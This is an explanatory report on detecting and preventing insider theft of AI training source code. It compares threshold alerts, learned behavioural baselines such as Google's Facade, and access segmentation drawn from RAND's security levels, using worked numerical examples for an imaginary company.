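Companies with many repositories can also weight them by sensitivity. Elastic's token rule and Google's rule do this crudely, by ignoring public repositories. A finer scheme might score each public repository 0, each ordinary private one 1 and each training repository 10, and raise an alert when a user's total reaches 30. An engineer who clones a dozen ordinary private repositories onto a new laptop would score 12 and raise no alert, while someone who copies three training repositories would score 30 and trigger one.

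Weighting repositories makes the detector more sensitive to the theft that matters most, while avoiding many routine alerts. But somebody has to label 4,000 repositories and keep the labels current. If an engineer forks a training repository under a new name and the fork gets the default weight, copying it adds only 1 point to a thief's score.

Weighting also shifts the false alarms to the training team. An engineer on that team who clones a dozen training repositories onto a new laptop scores 120 points, four times the threshold. The company could lower the weights for that team, but it would have to know which repositories each team normally reads.

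## The case for learning what each engineer normally reads

Suppose two engineers at the imaginary company each clone the same dozen training repositories in one afternoon. Ana works on the training system and has a new laptop. Ben works on payments and has never opened any of the twelve. A threshold would flag both or neither, but a colleague who knew them both would worry only about Ben, starting with the first repository he cloned.

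People who favour baselines want software to make that judgement. A baseline describes what an engineer, or a group of engineers in similar work, normally reads, and the detector measures how far each new read departs from it. Ana's clones raise no alert because she has read those repositories for years, but a single clone by Ben may raise one. If this works, it removes the false alerts about new laptops and catches thefts too small to reach any threshold.

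### The engineer's own past and the work of colleagues

The simplest baseline is the engineer's own history. It works badly for new employees, who have no history, and for anyone whose work has just changed. If Ben transfers to the training team on Monday, everything he reads that week is new to him.

A peer-group baseline compares engineers with people who do similar work. An engineer who changes teams looks normal as long as he reads what his new teammates read. But somebody has to define the group. If it's too small, an engineer with an unusual job will look suspicious every week, and if it covers a whole department, a thief can read most of the department's code without standing out.

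Splunk's *Monitoring use of Git repositories*, a guide for customers of its log-analysis software, recommends looking for the first time someone opens a repository, checking whether that access fits the person's role, and comparing their activity with their peers'. First-time reads are too common to use alone, because the imaginary company's engineers make about 400 first-time clones every working day. The detector also needs a way to identify which unfamiliar code is close to an engineer's work.

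### Measuring how unfamiliar a file is

Gates, Li and colleagues tried to measure that closeness in *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs* (2014), using a year of logs from a large organization's commercial source code repository. The repository had about 2,000 users and 512,000 files in 133,000 folders. They kept only the file reads and divided the year into an initial history period, ten training periods and one test period.

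In the test period, the average user read about 600 different files, and about 300 of those were new to that user. A detector that flagged users for reading any unfamiliar file would therefore have flagged nearly everyone.

Their solution was to use the folder tree, since files in the same folder usually belong to the same component. A file that the user has read before scores 0. For a new file, the method finds the nearest folder that also contains, at some depth, a file from the user's history, and computes

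score = log(steps from the new file up to the shared folder + 1) / log(steps from the new file up to the top of the tree + 1)

The file training/scheduler/queue.py is three steps from the top. If Ana has read another file in the scheduler folder, the shared folder is one step up and her score is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. If she has read only other parts of the training folder, her score is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79. Ben has read nothing under training, so his score is 1. The method compares the new file with each file in the user's history and keeps the lowest score.

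Gates and colleagues also tried treating two files as similar if mostly the same people had read them. The folder measure did better in their comparisons, so they used it for the theft tests. They still used other people's activity by scoring each user's current reads against every user's history. This gave each user a row of about 2,000 numbers, which they averaged over the training periods. If an engineer's new row differed sharply from their average row, their reading had changed relative to everyone else's.

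Each simulated theft added all the files in one of 24 folders to a user's record. Ten folders held 500 to 1,000 files, twelve held 1,000 to 2,500, and two held more than 5,000. A hasty thief took all the files during the test period. A patient thief knew how the detector worked and read one file from the target folder in advance, so that the rest would look close to familiar work. Reading that one file worked nearly as well as most of the more elaborate preparations tested.

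A patient thief can change their own access history but not their colleagues', so the measure that compared a user with everybody else held up much better than the ones that used only the user's own record. For patient thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files, Gates and colleagues multiplied this measure by the number of files new to the user and caught about 80% of the thefts at a false positive rate of 2.5%. Counting new files alone caught the same share, but with a false positive rate of just under 5%.

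Halving the false positive rate to 2.5% is a real gain, but with 2,000 users it still means flagging about 50 innocent people in each period, and the authors concede that this may be too many for some organizations. The simulated thefts were also fairly easy to detect. A theft of 1,000 files adds more than three times the usual number of new files, and the folders were chosen at random, whereas a real thief may want code close to their own work. The tests give little idea of how well the method would detect a theft of 50 important files.

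### PRODIGAL

A year earlier, *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) had applied baselines to nearly everything people did on their computers. The researchers' system, PRODIGAL, used monitoring software on the workstations of about 5,500 people, which produced about 5.5 million records a day of logins, emails, printing, web browsing and file use. The team computed more than 100 measures, such as the share of a person's file activity that involved removable drives. They compared each person's activity on a given day with that person's other days and with the activity of peers. Ranking days against the person's own other days worked best on their data.

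An independent team inserted invented thefts into the records. PRODIGAL's best detector had a 97.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen malicious day above a randomly chosen ordinary one. But its top 50 days included only 2 of that month's 44 malicious days, so an analyst with time for 50 cases would have spent 48 of them on ordinary days. Its top 5,000 included 37 of the malicious days. Senator and colleagues described the system as not yet ready for deployment.

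That detector learned in an unusual way, without examples of theft. It created artificial records by drawing each measure independently of the others, then learned to tell these from real ones. Google later built a detector on a similar idea.

### Products that watched source code

Companies soon began selling tools that build baselines for code repositories. Perforce and Interset (2015) announced Helix Threat Detection, which used Perforce's logs to give risk scores to people, machines, projects and activities. They said early customers had detected departing employees trying to steal source code, contractors trying to reach projects they weren't authorized to see, and outsiders using compromised accounts. Interset also advertised its technology as working "without false positives or white noise", which no detector in the published research comes close to achieving.

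Interset's chief executive, Dale Quayle, told Fortune (2015) that normal patterns provide "a fingerprint of how people work". As an example, the company said an unnamed semiconductor manufacturer had used Interset's software to uncover more than half a dozen contractors copying over 500,000 files a day. If the account is accurate, the theft was serious, but a fixed threshold would also have found copying on that scale. The example therefore doesn't show that the software could detect reading that was unusual only for the person doing it.

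Micro Focus later sold Interset's software. The *Repository* page of its administrator's guide lists GitHub Enterprise, Bitbucket Server and Perforce as sources of repository logs, which record events such as a user fetching files from a particular folder. The product builds a baseline for each user and assigns a risk score from 0 to 100. Micro Focus claimed in a presentation that the product had found people removing source code.

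Exabeam describes a clothing company that combined GitHub's logs with personnel records to learn normal employee behaviour. The company found that a few former employees still had working credentials and were using them. A company can find this without a baseline by checking its active accounts against a list of people who have left.

Dark Reading's *Code Theft* goes further and argues that comparison with peers could catch a worker who takes a little code every week and never crosses a threshold. The article doesn't test whether slow accumulation looks different from ordinary work. None of these commercial claims comes with a measured recall or false positive rate.

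### How Facade scores a single access

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a baseline in daily use. It describes a detector that Google has used to look for insider threats since 2018. The detector scores each access separately, because a thief may need only one critical document, and a detector triggered only by a large volume of accesses would miss that theft.

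Facade's design is based on how a security analyst investigates. An analyst who sees somebody open a sensitive file wants to know the person's role, team and projects, and whether they work with the team that owns the file. Facade approximates this with two descriptions, one of the resource (the document, database table or internal service) and one of the person.

Facade describes a resource by who has used it before, not by what it contains. Suppose Ana has opened a design document for the job scheduler six times, Chen three times and Dev once. Facade represents the document by each person's share of those ten visits, which is 0.6 for Ana, 0.3 for Chen and 0.1 for Dev. A new document needs no special treatment once a few people have opened it, and its description changes as different people start to use it.

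Facade describes a person mainly by their colleagues, whom it finds in four ways:

- People in the same meetings count, with more weight for frequent meetings and less for crowded ones.
- People who review the person's code, or whose code the person reviews, count by how often and how recently they did so.
- Colleagues under the same manager count fully, and those who share only the manager's manager count half.
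- Everybody in the same cost center, a unit that Google uses for its accounts, counts equally.

Facade's description of each person also includes their job family and roughly how long they have worked at Google. Facade refreshes these descriptions daily, so a transfer soon changes a person's baseline without retraining. It handles new employees in the same way.

Facade then uses one neural network to turn the description of the person into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the resource, with a separate network for each type of resource. It measures the cosine distance between the two lists, which depends on the angle between them. If Ana's list were (1, 0) and the document's were (0.8, 0.6), her distance from the document would be 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If Ben's list were (0, 1), his distance would be 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Real lists are much longer, but a larger distance still means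 a more suspicious access.

### Learning from mismatched pairs

Google has billions of records of ordinary work but too few of theft to train Facade on, so Facade treats nearly all past accesses as innocent and creates artificial suspicious ones. If Ana opened the scheduler document and Ben opened a billing document, Facade pairs Ana with the billing document and Ben with the scheduler document. It trains the networks to put real pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart, using ten mismatched pairs for every real one.

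Some mismatched pairs are plausible. If Ana and Chen do the same job, Ana could easily have opened Chen's document. These pairs needn't ruin the training, and working out what the networks learn shows why.

Call the resource a and the person c, as the authors do (for "action" and "context"). P(a,c) is the share of all real accesses in which that person uses that resource. P(a) is the resource's share of all accesses, and P(c) is the person's. If Facade shuffles people and resources at random, the pair turns up with frequency P(a)P(c). The comparison between real and shuffled data therefore comes down to the ratio

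P(a,c) / (P(a)P(c))

Statisticians call this ratio the lift. A high lift means the person uses the resource more than chance would predict, and a low lift means they use it less.

Suppose a company has two engineers, Ana and Ben, and two repositories, scheduler and billing. The engineers make 100 reads in total. Ana reads the scheduler 18 times and billing twice. Ben reads the scheduler twice and billing 78 times. Ana makes 20% of the reads and Ben 80%, and the scheduler receives 20% and billing 80%.

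| Pair | Share of real reads | Share after shuffling | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and scheduler | 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 4.5 |
| Ana and billing | 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Ben and scheduler | 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Ben and billing | 0.78 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | about 1.22 |

Ben's reads of billing are by far the most common event, but Ana's reads of the scheduler have the highest lift. Facade wouldn't rate her as more suspicious for working on a repository that few people use, or for reading less than Ben does. Each engineer reads the other's repository only an eighth as often as chance would predict, so those reads are the suspicious ones.

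The authors prove that training on mismatched pairs ranks accesses by lift. For each pair, training looks for the score x that minimises

P(a,c) ℓ(−x) + α P(a)P(c) ℓ(x)

Here ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the number inside its brackets grows, and α is the weight given to mismatched pairs. Real accesses push the score down and mismatched ones push it up. The best score is where the two balance, and setting the derivative to zero gives

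α ℓ′(x) / ℓ′(−x) = P(a,c) / (P(a)P(c))

The left side falls as x rises, so a higher score always means a lower lift. With a standard penalty, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^−t), and α = 1, the best score is minus the natural logarithm of the lift. Ana's reads of the scheduler would score about −1.5, Ben's reads of billing about −0.2, and the two suspicious pairs about 2.1.

This also addresses the worry that some mismatched pairs are reasonable. If Ana and Chen do the same job, shuffling sometimes pairs Ana with Chen's documents, but such pairs are also common in the real data, so their lift stays high. The proof assumes that shuffling is random, with no check that the two people differ, and that the model can give every pair its ideal score. Facade does check that they differ, has limited data, and uses a somewhat different penalty, so the proof explains the method but doesn't guarantee its accuracy.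 In a test, deliberately replacing 5% of the mismatched pairs with real ones seemed to improve detection slightly.

### From suspicious events to suspicious people

A security team investigates people, so Facade combines each person's events. Before combining them, it removes unusual accesses that several people with similar colleagues made to similar resources at about the same time. If five engineers on one team suddenly start reading the billing system, they have probably begun a joint project. A thief would have to recruit other people or compromise their accounts to hide behind this filter.

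Facade groups each person's remaining accesses into clusters by similarity, then adds up the highest score from each cluster. Suppose Ben opens 40 pages of one unfamiliar system, with scores up to 0.9. These accesses form one cluster and add 0.9 to his total. If another engineer opens one page in each of three unrelated systems, with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, that engineer's total is 2.4.

Adding up every event would have put Ben far ahead, even though loading one web page can generate dozens of requests. Averaging would have let a thief hide suspicious reads among many ordinary ones. The clusters mostly avoid both problems, though someone could still construct cases in which extra harmless activity lowers the total.

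### The trial with fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, Google asked fifteen employees to act as thieves for two weeks under supervision. Most were software engineers, and all had an interest in security. They used their existing credentials to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, choosing among four targets: a media sharing platform, an unreleased hardware product, AI research and security research. The AI research volunteers sought unpublished papers, project documents, source code and model weights. Google did not give the volunteers a detailed plan, and they took no data out of the company.

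Investigators used the volunteers' reports to identify 980 attack events. The researchers then asked how many of the company's highest-scoring events an analyst would have to check before reaching some of the 980, assuming the analyst recognizes every attack event they check. The daily figures below assume 10 billion events a year, roughly the number the researchers report after removing repeats.

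| Share of all events checked | Events to check each day | What the analysts would find |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000,000 | about 80 | The highest-scoring attack event |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 270 | Four attack events, all aimed at the hardware product |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2,700 | Almost 10% of the hardware events, and at least one event from three of the four targets |

The often-quoted false positive rate of 0.0003% comes from the top row. At that rate, Facade detects the most obvious attack event but misses nearly all of the other 979. Detecting one event can be enough, since it may start an investigation that uncovers the rest, and many of the missed events were as innocuous as looking somebody up in the staff directory. But the rate is little help in estimating the chance of catching any particular thief.

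The per-person results are a better guide. Each day, Facade ranked everybody by their last seven days of activity, and the evaluation assumed that analysts would audit the ten highest-ranked people they hadn't audited in the past week. This found 3 to 4 of the 15 volunteers. Simpler ways of combining event scores, such as adding them up, needed orders of magnitude more audits to do as well.

So recall, counted by thief, was between 20% and 27%. Finding three or four thieves among more than 100,000 employees with at most 140 audits, ten a day for two weeks, is impressive. But it is far from dependable protection, since the other eleven or twelve volunteers spent two weeks looking for secrets and never reached the top of the list.

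A Facade model trained on data that ended a year before the attack did about as well as a newer one at the lowest false positive rates. In another test, the attack events were copied into the training data as if they were ordinary work. With four copies of each event, Facade still found some of them at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance. If a thief opens the same document repeatedly, the first visit still scores highly, but later visits look less strange because the thief is now part of the document's history.

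Facade's record outside the trial is harder to judge. Its authors write that in its first weeks it uncovered several serious incidents that nobody had suspected, but they give no count. In the conference talk *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) said that it scans billions of events a day and announced a free version of the code for other companies to use.

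### Why a rate of 0.1% is unusable at Google

A detector needs a very low false positive rate because companies log so many events. If a company logs 10 million events a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 10,000 false alerts daily, and analysts would soon stop reading them. Academic detectors often report rates above 1%, which would mean more than 100,000 false alerts a day at the same volume.

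The same rate is more manageable at a smaller company. The imaginary company's engineers make 20,000 reads a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces 20 false alerts. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take five hours, or most of a full-time analyst's day. At a rate of 3 in a million, the company would get a false alert about once every three weeks.

A small company can't assume it will match Google's rates. Facade learned from about 10 billion events, while a company with 20,000 reads a day would collect only 5 million in a working year. Nobody has published a test of whether the method still ranks people well with two thousand times less data.

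Collecting the records also takes a lot of work. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) wrote in an earlier version of *Facade* that making all the necessary logs available took several years. A threshold rule needs only the code host's log, but this kind of baseline also needs calendars, code reviews and personnel records.

### Employee privacy and bias

A system that studies whom employees meet and what they read could easily become oppressive. Kantchelian and colleagues restrict Facade to company systems, leave out personal accounts and general web browsing, and monitor only types of activity that may involve sensitive resources. Facade draws its facts about each person from information that anyone inside Google can already see, and it excludes private or hidden meetings.

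The paper reports that none of the employee categories checked appeared too often in the final results. The categories and figures are unpublished, so outsiders can't verify this. Employees can read how the method works, but Google keeps the trained model and individual feature values private.

Ranking by lift should give some protection to people with unusual jobs, as it does to Ana in the two-repository example, but it can't protect everyone. A new engineer has few meetings and code reviews to explain their reads, and an engineer who helps other teams with difficult bugs will keep opening unfamiliar systems. At the imaginary company, these two groups would probably account for many of the false alerts.

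### Applying Facade to source code

The published trial covered documents, database tables, and requests to internal websites and services, but didn't use version control logs. For the AI research target, 260 of the 325 attack events were web or service requests, 60 involved documents, and 5 involved tables. Some of the requests may have gone to sites that display code, but the paper doesn't list them separately. Facade therefore has no published result for clones or fetches, even though one group of volunteers was looking for AI source code.

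Adapting it to cloning looks feasible. According to the paper, adding a new type of activity takes only some configuration, retraining, and a log of who accessed which resource and when. GitHub's clone records contain that information. Automated accounts, such as build systems, would need a different description because they have no meetings or manager.

Facade's results would depend heavily on what counts as a resource. It was less successful with web and service requests than with documents, and its authors suspect that a server's name is too crude a label for what someone did there. If a company labelled every clone with the name of its code host, Ana's and Ben's reads would look identical. Labelling by repository would separate them, but it would fail at a company with a monorepo, and Facade ignores any resource that more than 2,000 people use in a day. Perforce's file-by-file records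 would suit the method better.

The Facade paper says the system's main limitation is that it can't distinguish a malicious act from a person's everyday work when the two look the same. It calls Facade unsuitable for catching an employee who steals sensitive files directly related to their own role, and Google relies on other defences for that. The trial couldn't test this limitation because the volunteers were told to look outside their normal work.

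At the imaginary company, a Facade-like detector might catch Ben, or an outsider who had stolen his token, at the first training repository. It would probably miss Ana if she copied all 60, and her history would also help hide an outsider who had stolen her token. A baseline is least able to catch people who already know how the training system works.

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that anomaly detection would serve no purpose if every employee were trustworthy, every device were secure, and everyone could access only what their work required. A company can't make every employee trustworthy or every device secure by changing a setting, but it can decide who can read its training code.

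## The case for restricting sensitive code to those who need it

Segmentation means dividing code so that each person can read only the parts their work requires. A baseline might flag Ben, the payments engineer, when he clones his first training repository. If he has no permission to read that repository, the code host blocks the clone and the company doesn't need a detector to catch him.

Supporters of restricting access argue that it prevents theft, which a detector can only report. An employee can't copy code he can't read, whether he tries to take it in a minute or over a year. They add that restricting access also makes detectors more useful. If everyone may browse the training code, an employee might be reading it out of curiosity, but if only a small group has access, there are fewer innocent explanations for an unusual read.

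### How far one stolen account reaches

Suppose all 2,000 engineers at the imaginary company can read all 4,000 repositories. A thief who takes over any engineer's account can then copy the training system. If the company restricts the 60 training repositories to the 150 engineers who need them, a thief who takes over one account at random has a 7.5% chance (150 in 2,000) of being able to copy it.

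That figure rises if the thief takes over several accounts. With k random accounts, the probability that at least one can read the training code is about

1 − (1 − 0.075)^k

This comes to 0.32 for five accounts and 0.54 for ten. So a company loses much of the benefit if one wave of fake login pages captures ten of its accounts.

Thieves can also choose whose account to target. Engineers publish papers and describe their jobs on networking sites, so an outsider who wants training code can look for one of the 150 and may need only that person's account. The restriction doesn't hinder an employee among the 150. Ana, who works on the training system, can copy all 60 repositories as easily as before.

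Restricting access does make her easier to watch, though. A daily false positive rate of 1% produces 20 false alerts a day across the whole company, but only 1.5 among the 150. If the security team can check 20 alerts a day, it could accept a false positive rate of about 13% for this group and make the detector much more sensitive. It is uncertain how much this would improve recall, since all 150 have good reasons to read training code and their thefts would look more like ordinary work.

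Refused requests are useful evidence too. A single refusal may only mean that Ben followed an old link, but if his account is denied access to 30 training repositories within an hour, somebody should call him. A host may log only successful clones, so the company should make a request that it knows will fail and check whether the host records it.

### Separate repositories and folder permissions

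On most Git hosts, permission to read a repository covers all its files and history. Organizations therefore usually segment code by putting sensitive code in separate repositories that only certain teams can read. Some hosts let every member of an organization read its repositories by default, so an administrator also has to check that setting.

Moving sensitive code into a restricted repository protects new work much better than old work. If the company moves its training code and deletes the old folder from the shared repository, the earlier versions stay in that repository's history, and anyone who can clone it still gets them. The company can rewrite the history to remove them, but that doesn't remove the copies already on engineers' laptops.

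Centralized version control systems such as Perforce can set read permission for each folder, so the training code can stay in the same depot as everything else. An administrator might let all engineers read the depot, exclude them from the training folder, and then add the training team back. A rule further down the list that grants broad access can reopen the folder by mistake, so the rules are worth testing with an ordinary engineer's account after each change.

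Git can't withhold particular files from someone who makes an ordinary clone, and partial clones don't help because the client can still request the missing files. A company with a Git monorepo would have to move its sensitive code to a separate repository before it could restrict who reads that code.

### Letting people use code without reading it

Many engineers need to use the training code but not to read it. The training team can give them a compiled package, which a computer can run but people find hard to read. The team can also run the code as a service, so that engineers submit training jobs over the network and get the results back.

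Running sensitive code as a service usually hides more of it than distributing it as a package. A service keeps the code on machines that its users can't read, although its error messages and logs may still reveal settings. A thief with a compiled package can try to reconstruct how it works. Much AI code is written in Python, which programmers commonly distribute as readable source, so packaging it without further processing hides almost nothing.

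Both methods slow down the people who use them. An engineer who finds a fault in a package can't look for the cause or suggest a fix, and has to wait for the training team. An engineer who doesn't know that the training team has already written a fast data loader may spend a month writing another. Engineers who favour one shared repository consider this duplicated work a major objection to segmentation.

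### Why review rules don't restrict reading

Limiting who can approve changes to sensitive code does not limit who can read or clone it, though companies sometimes assume it does. GitHub and GitLab support a "code owners" file, which lists the people responsible for each part of a repository. A company can require one of them to approve a change before it enters the main branch.

This rule applies only when somebody tries to add a change, so it doesn't affect a person who clones the repository and leaves. The imaginary company could require three approvals for every edit to its training code and still let all 2,000 engineers copy it.

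The file can help a company plan its segmentation, since the owners of a folder are likely to be among those who need to read that folder. It can also help a thief by showing who knows most about the valuable parts.

### Temporary access

Some of the 150 engineers need the training code only occasionally. The company can remove their permanent access and let them request it when they need it. Each time, the engineer gives a reason, someone on the training team approves the request, and the access ends automatically after a day or a week.

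*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND on how AI developers can protect their technical secrets, describes a system of this kind for administrators of sensitive machines. The administrator gets a short-lived credential tied to a ticket or change request. The system later removes the privileges, and the company keeps a record of how the administrator used them.

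Suppose 50 of the 150 engineers need access on only two of the 21 working days in a month, and have it only on those days. On an average day, about 105 people could read the training code, and the chance that a randomly chosen account could read it would fall from 0.075 to about 0.052. An intruder who holds an account for several weeks could improve those odds by waiting until its owner gets permission, or by requesting it in the owner's name.

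Copies also remain after access expires. An engineer with one day's access can clone the repository that day and keep it. Temporary access works best against theft attempted outside the access period.

If each of the 50 engineers makes one request a month, the company handles 600 a year. If each request takes ten minutes of the engineer's and approver's combined time, that adds up to 100 hours. If engineers also wait two hours for each answer, they wait 1,200 hours in total. Busy approvers may also start to accept every request without reading it. And when a training run fails at night, nobody wants to wait until morning for approval, so companies usually need an emergency route that grants access at once and has somebody review it the next morning.

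### Removing rights that people no longer use

People gain permissions when they join a team, and nobody complains if they keep them after leaving, so access can grow without anyone deciding to relax the rules. If 12 engineers a year move from the training team to other work without losing access, the number of people who can read the training code grows from 150 to 210 in five years. The chance that a randomly chosen account can read it rises to 0.105.

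The third of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five security levels includes a list of named people for each restricted area, a documented approval for every change, and regular reviews that compare the list with the permissions in force. The comparison matters because a person can have access by several routes. For example, an engineer removed from the training team keeps their access if an administrator also gave them permission directly.

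Repository telemetry can make these reviews easier. A company could revoke access for anyone who hasn't read a training repository for 90 days and let them request it again. On GitHub, this requires a streamed copy of the logs. The method will miss engineers who no longer need the code but whose laptops still fetch it automatically, so a change of job should also trigger a review.

### Build systems and search tools that read everything

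A build system that compiles the whole product needs to read most of its code. If the company gives one build account access to all 4,000 repositories, and every engineer can edit the instructions for their own team's builds, Ben can write a build that copies the training code. All 2,000 engineers can do the same, so the probability that a random account can reach the training code returns to 1.

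The company can avoid this by building the training code on separate machines, with a credential that only the training team's jobs can use. A more flexible method gives each job a short-lived token for only the repositories it needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and suggest assembling the sensitive parts only when a job runs, then removing or restricting the result, so fewer complete copies exist.

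Code search, backups and security scanners can also expose restricted code. A search tool that indexes every repository must check each user's permissions, or it will display lines from repositories that user can't open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI coding assistant with broad access might likewise reveal restricted material to someone without permission. A company that restricts its training code therefore has to examine every program that can read it, which may take longer than deciding which people should have access.

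### Dividing an AI training system

The secrets in AI training code are worth protecting partly because they save so much computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A competitor that steals a method can also keep using it in later models, if it has the computers, data and engineers.

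The table divides the imaginary company's 60 training repositories into four compartments, or separately restricted parts. The numbers are invented.

| Compartment | What it contains | Repositories | Engineers who read only this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipes | The techniques and settings for a training run | 8 | 30 |
| Data pipelines | Programs that clean, filter and generate training data | 20 | 45 |
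| Efficiency methods | Ways to train with less memory or computing | 12 | 25 |
| Cluster software | Programs that schedule jobs, spread them over many processors and recover from failures | 20 | 35 |

The other 15 of the 150 engineers need all four compartments. Some investigate training runs that go wrong. If a model suddenly gets worse halfway through training, the cause could be bad data, a poor setting, a shortcut in the arithmetic or a faulty processor. An engineer who can see only one compartment may never find it. Others design experiments that change the data and the recipe together.

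A randomly chosen account now has a 0.75% chance of having access to the whole training system (15 of 2,000 accounts) and a 2.25% chance of having access to the recipes (45 of 2,000). Unlike the outer restriction, these compartments also limit what employees on the training team can copy. Ana works on the job scheduler, so she could copy 20 repositories instead of 60, and none of them would contain a recipe. She might still see parts of a recipe, because the scheduler receives each job's settings and may write them to its logs.

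The recipes are probably the most sensitive compartment, despite having the fewest repositories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how hard it is to steal, and some of the most important ideas are very compact. A company that protected only its largest repositories could therefore leave its best idea in an unrestricted settings file. Cluster software is bulkier and may resemble software anyone can download for free, but a thief needs it or a substitute to get a working copy of the system.

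Repository permissions also don't cover every place an idea exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people can pass on some techniques in a short conversation or read them from a screen. Segmentation therefore protects a large working system from theft better than it protects a single idea.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting AI developers' technical secrets. They illustrate their five levels with an imaginary company where a researcher who works on training data wants to know how the data affects another team's efficient training recipe.

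| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What happens when the researcher asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She opens the other team's repository and reads the full recipe, as any employee could |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | She has no default access, and the other team's lead sends her a summary |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A member of the other team prepares a summary without the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel |
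| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Two people approve the transfer, her copy carries a unique marker, and each compartment has its own encryption keys |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary between separate buildings on physical media |

Level 2 already provides much of the protection against a stolen account. An outsider who takes over the researcher's account gets her own team's material and the summary, but not the recipe. However, level 2 relies largely on managers' judgement. Level 3 adds formal lists, technical enforcement and monitoring of what moves between compartments.

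That monitoring could expose an employee who is slowly collecting a system. In an open company, the employee can copy one more repository each day without asking anybody, but in a divided company they have to request material from each compartment they don't belong to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one destination. Level 3 also includes software that learns each user's normal behaviour, so the authors treat these baselines as a complement to segmentation.

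An insider can still take whatever is in their own compartment, even at level 5. The levels are based on a literature search and the judgement of 20 experts, consulted through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. They reflect informed opinion about what would stop a thief and include no measured results from companies that tried them.

The experts agreed strongly about compartments but disagreed about expensive security measures. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be costly, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at level 3. They consider level 5's ban on working in more than one top compartment especially difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

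### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Press reports in July 2025 described a policy at OpenAI called "information tenting". *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched* (Gülen, 2025) reported that it restricted employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products, citing the development of OpenAI's o1 model as an example. *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (McKay) said it also limited who could discuss projects in shared spaces. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, even senior staff were walled off from one another depending on the project.

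The evidence for this is thin. Gülen and McKay both relied on the Financial Times, which cited unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). A policy on who may see or discuss an algorithm probably affects repository permissions, but the reports don't establish how OpenAI divided its code.

The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tighter repository permissions wouldn't have prevented this, because a company can collect those answers by sending questions to a public product, without reading any source code. The permissions protect against theft of the source code itself, which OpenAI may also have had reason to fear.

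In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to make major improvements by July 2027 in how well its internal systems resist attempts to compromise its models and their training. By January 2027, it also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell from it who at the company can read which code.

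Anthropic has also studied a much stricter form of separation, in which important work would run on isolated networks with few remote connections. *Previous goals* (2026) records that by May 2026, early discussions had left the company sceptical that this was feasible within one to two years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it hasn't published a figure. It also planned to move some of the systems that run its finished models into isolated environments soon. Isolated networks wouldn't by themselves determine which employees can read which repositories, but Anthropic's measurements could help show how much this kind of security slows AI research.

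## The case for one repository open to all engineers

RAND's experts want AI developers to divide their sensitive code into compartments, but Google, Meta and the Russian search company Yandex each keep most of their code in a single repository, called a monorepo. Google lets nearly all its engineers read nearly all of it.

Supporters of a single repository open to all engineers argue that engineers work faster and build better software when they can read, reuse and correct each other's code. They also think a company can protect itself without hiding code from its staff, by designing products that stay secure even if an attacker reads the source and by recording who reads which code.

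### Google's single repository

*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) gives Google's reasons for this choice. In January 2015 the repository contained about a billion files, including nine million unique source files with two billion lines of code. More than 25,000 developers used it. On a typical working day they made 16,000 changes, and automated systems made another 24,000.

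A single repository can hold one version of each shared library, so teams don't depend on versions that conflict. Suppose a training program uses a data loader and a checkpoint writer, and both rely on the same compression library. If the loader needs version 1 and the writer needs version 2, engineers often can't build the training program. At Google, an engineer who updates a shared library can, in the same change, update every program that uses it.

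Engineers can also change the whole codebase at once. A developer can rename a function in thousands of files with a single commit, so no program still calls the old name. Specialists can improve code that belongs to other teams. Google's compiler team tuned settings centrally, and between 2014 and 2015 the processor time that Google's Java programs spent on garbage collection (clearing unused data from memory) fell by more than half.

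Potvin and Levenberg admit that these benefits are expensive. Google had to build its own version control system, Piper, because it found no existing product that could handle a repository of this size. Openness also leads some teams to skip writing documentation, because other engineers can read the code instead. Those engineers then rely on internal details that the teams never meant to expose, and the teams have trouble removing those details later.

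Google's repository isn't completely open. Piper can set permissions for each file, and Google can restrict important configuration files and business-critical algorithms. Over 99% of the billion files are visible to all full-time engineers, but the rest could still number as many as ten million. The imaginary company's training system makes up 1.5% of its repositories, so the company could follow Google's example fairly closely and still deny most of its engineers access to the training code.

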